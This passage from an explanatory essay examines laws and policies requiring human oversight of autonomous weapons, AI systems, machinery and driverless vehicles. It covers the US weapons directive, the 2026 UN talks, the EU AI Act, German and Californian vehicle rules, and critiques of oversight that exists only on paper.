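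The exemption therefore applies to weapons whose supervisors have the least time to act. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and by definition the operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to end the engagement.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The phrase requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. A commander who lets a drone attack any enemy radar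 in one valley for one hour has made all four decisions, and in some circumstances that might be enough, though nobody approves the individual strikes.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete:

- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.
- The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
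- The operator needs feedback on the system's status and a clear procedure for switching functions off.
- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and review the training periodically.

These duties are easier to test than "appropriate judgment", and they address real failures, such as the confusion over automatic mode that Hawley describes in the second Patriot shootdown.

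People have read the general phrase very differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) described the original directive of November 2012 as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and understood it to require a human "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. The Congressional Research Service now stresses that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the department kept the wording on human judgment when it revised the directive, and that this wording had been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to resolve the ambiguity.

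The deputy defense secretary can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need, although a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It therefore doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies.

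### The case for a ban and the case against

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They argue that these weapons may malfunction, that nobody may be accountable for the weapons' actions, and that the weapons may be unable to comply with the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The second judgment is particularly hard to delegate to a machine because it depends on how much the target matters at that moment in the campaign.

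Others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Governments have not agreed on a definition of this phrase either. Its advantage over "appropriate judgment" is that "meaningful" leads people to ask whether the person could have made a difference. A soldier who has two seconds to approve a target based on the machine's own label formally has control, but it would be hard to call that control meaningful.

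The military case against such limits has three main parts, and they don't all support the same weapons.

Speed is the best argument for automatic missile defence, because waiting for human approval can mean being hit. The argument is much weaker for a drone that searches for people over several hours, since a one-minute delay would seldom endanger anyone on its own side.

An enemy who jams the radio link to a remotely steered drone has usually defeated it, and the Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of autonomous weapons is that they can operate without reliable communications. But an operator can choose a target before the link fails, as with a fire-and-forget missile. Jamming is therefore a better reason to let a weapon complete an attack alone than to let it choose the target. Jamming also affects the directive's own safeguard, because a jammed weapon can't receive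 more input from its operator and would have to break off the attack.

In a March 2018 paper, the American government argued that automating identification, tracking, selection and engagement can make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This may well be true of some weapons. But most of these functions could also assist an operator who still makes the final choice, so the argument supports better sensors and software at least as much as it supports removing the operator. To show that removing the operator itself protects civilians, a government would have to compare the same weapon with and without an operator's approval. A comparison of this kind is also missing for driverless taxis.

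Fear plays little part in these official arguments. Campaigners come closest to appealing to fear when they cite the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". But people who aren't afraid of a machine can still think it wrong for the machine to decide to kill, and more reliable software would not remove that objection.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

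Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

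The treaty's members decide by consensus, however, so a large majority was not enough. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, instead says Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.

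The 128 member states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one.

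The United States is organising to use many more unmanned weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command to begin initial operations. The command's mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. If the number of drones grows faster than the number of operators, each operator will have less time per drone, whatever the eventual treaty requires.

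### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a surgical robot that carries out part of an operation by itself.

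| What the overseer must be able to do | What could get in the way in an operating theatre |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Attention fades when faults are rare |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Knowing about the tendency may not prevent it |
| Interpret its output correctly | The robot may announce a sensible step and then carry it out badly |
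| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Nobody can reverse a cut, and a surgeon who seldom operates by hand may lose the skill to take over |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A gripper that stops may still be holding an artery |

The first two abilities are the most doubtful. Mackworth's watchkeepers did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive, so a training manual's warning about overreliance is unlikely to achieve much alone. The last ability depends mainly on the machine. The surgeon just has to press a button in time, but even a vigilant surgeon can't stop the robot safely unless engineers have designed a way to do so.

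The Act requires the maker to make oversight possible and the organisation using the system to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is an improvement on blaming whoever was at the controls. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because the Patriot crews had merely made each other more confident by reporting the same thing.

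The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert about any present or impending danger that requires intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

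An engineer could build most of this. The regulation also requires the machine either to work in an enclosed area or to detect people and obstacles itself, so supervision is an extra layer of protection for bystanders, like the emergency stop in a fenced factory.

The alert is the weak point, because a machine that misidentifies a danger, as the Cruise taxi did, can't warn anyone about it. The regulation can ensure that the supervisory function is switched on, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching the screen. There is also no fixed limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

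Both European laws are more explicit about public confidence than the weapons directive. The AI Act's first article lists the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. So lawmakers wanted people to trust these machines enough to use them, but they didn't test whether a designated overseer produces that trust. The household-robot study suggests that an overseer whom users don't know may not produce it.

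### Cars and lorries

California licenses companies to run cars without a driver aboard. The company must have a communication link that lets a remote operator follow the car's location and status and talk to passengers. A 2021 German law also allows driverless cars, but assigns a person outside the car the role of "technical supervisor".

The German supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must alert the supervisor early enough for a decision, propose a manoeuvre and provide enough data to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or deactivate the automatic driving. If an approved manoeuvre would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. Waymo describes its remote assistance in similar terms, but German law makes the arrangement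 mandatory and requires the owner's insurance to cover the supervisor's liability.

Like the European machinery rules, the German law offers little protection against a car that is confidently wrong.

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained person aboard any automated vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Supporters, including the Teamsters union, which represents lorry drivers, argued that a runaway lorry can do far more damage than a car and that driverless lorries would put drivers out of work. The bill also called for a later report on public safety and employment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary because regulators already had the power to write suitable rules. He asked the state's labour agency to work on the effects on jobs. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

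Different reasons for requiring a human lead to different rules. If the aim is to protect jobs, the person has to be aboard, since a remote supervisor shared among many lorries would replace most of the drivers. If the aim is to reassure passengers, a person aboard is also better than one in an office, judging by Eurobarometer, but lorries are an odd place to start because they have no passengers. If the aim is safety, the law should depend on evidence about crashes with and without a person aboard, and it should lapse if that person makes no difference. Californian lawmakers combined safety and jobs in one requirement, so a good safety record alone would not have settled the argument.

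### When the human is a formality

Critics argue that legally requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In 2022, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems because somebody is nominally in charge. Hawley made a similar point about poorly trained Patriot crews.

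The usual reply is that a rule can specify what the human needs, including time, information, training and the authority to stop the machine. Some lawmakers are trying to do this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. Operators must also get adequate monitoring data, and the system must record how it selected targets.

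The draft handles information and authority better than time. A weapon can have a working abort button that nobody can reach before the missile launches. The German wording, "enough time to spare", has the same problem, because a tired engineer may need more time than an alert one.

Legislators can write specific time limits into law. A California law whose requirements begin in July 2026 lets emergency officials mark out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and gives the company two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. That limit is easy to check, but telling a car to leave won't help if it is stuck waiting for a remote worker's answer, as cars were in the San Francisco power cut.

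A rule could also set a standard for the supervisor's performance. Airports already test screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. A regulator could similarly require a robot company to show its supervisors staged faults during normal shifts, without warning. If the supervisors caught 29 in a row, the regulator could be about 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of such faults, because supervisors who caught only 90 percent would catch 29 in a row less than 5 percent of the time. The tests would also give supervisors more to do. However, the staged faults would have to resemble real failures, and they couldn't include types of failure that nobody has thought of.

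Operators need protection from punishment as well as the authority and means to stop a machine. If they expect a reprimand for every needless stop, they will become reluctant to intervene, even if the law and the control panel allow it. Companies and armies could agree not to discipline people for stopping a machine in good faith, and regulators could check the records to see whether they keep to the agreement.

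The Senate draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The accident investigations lacked data on near misses. With a good record of them, the department could begin to estimate what share of a weapon's errors its operators catch. That work would require staff, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting funding for its operational testing office by two thirds.
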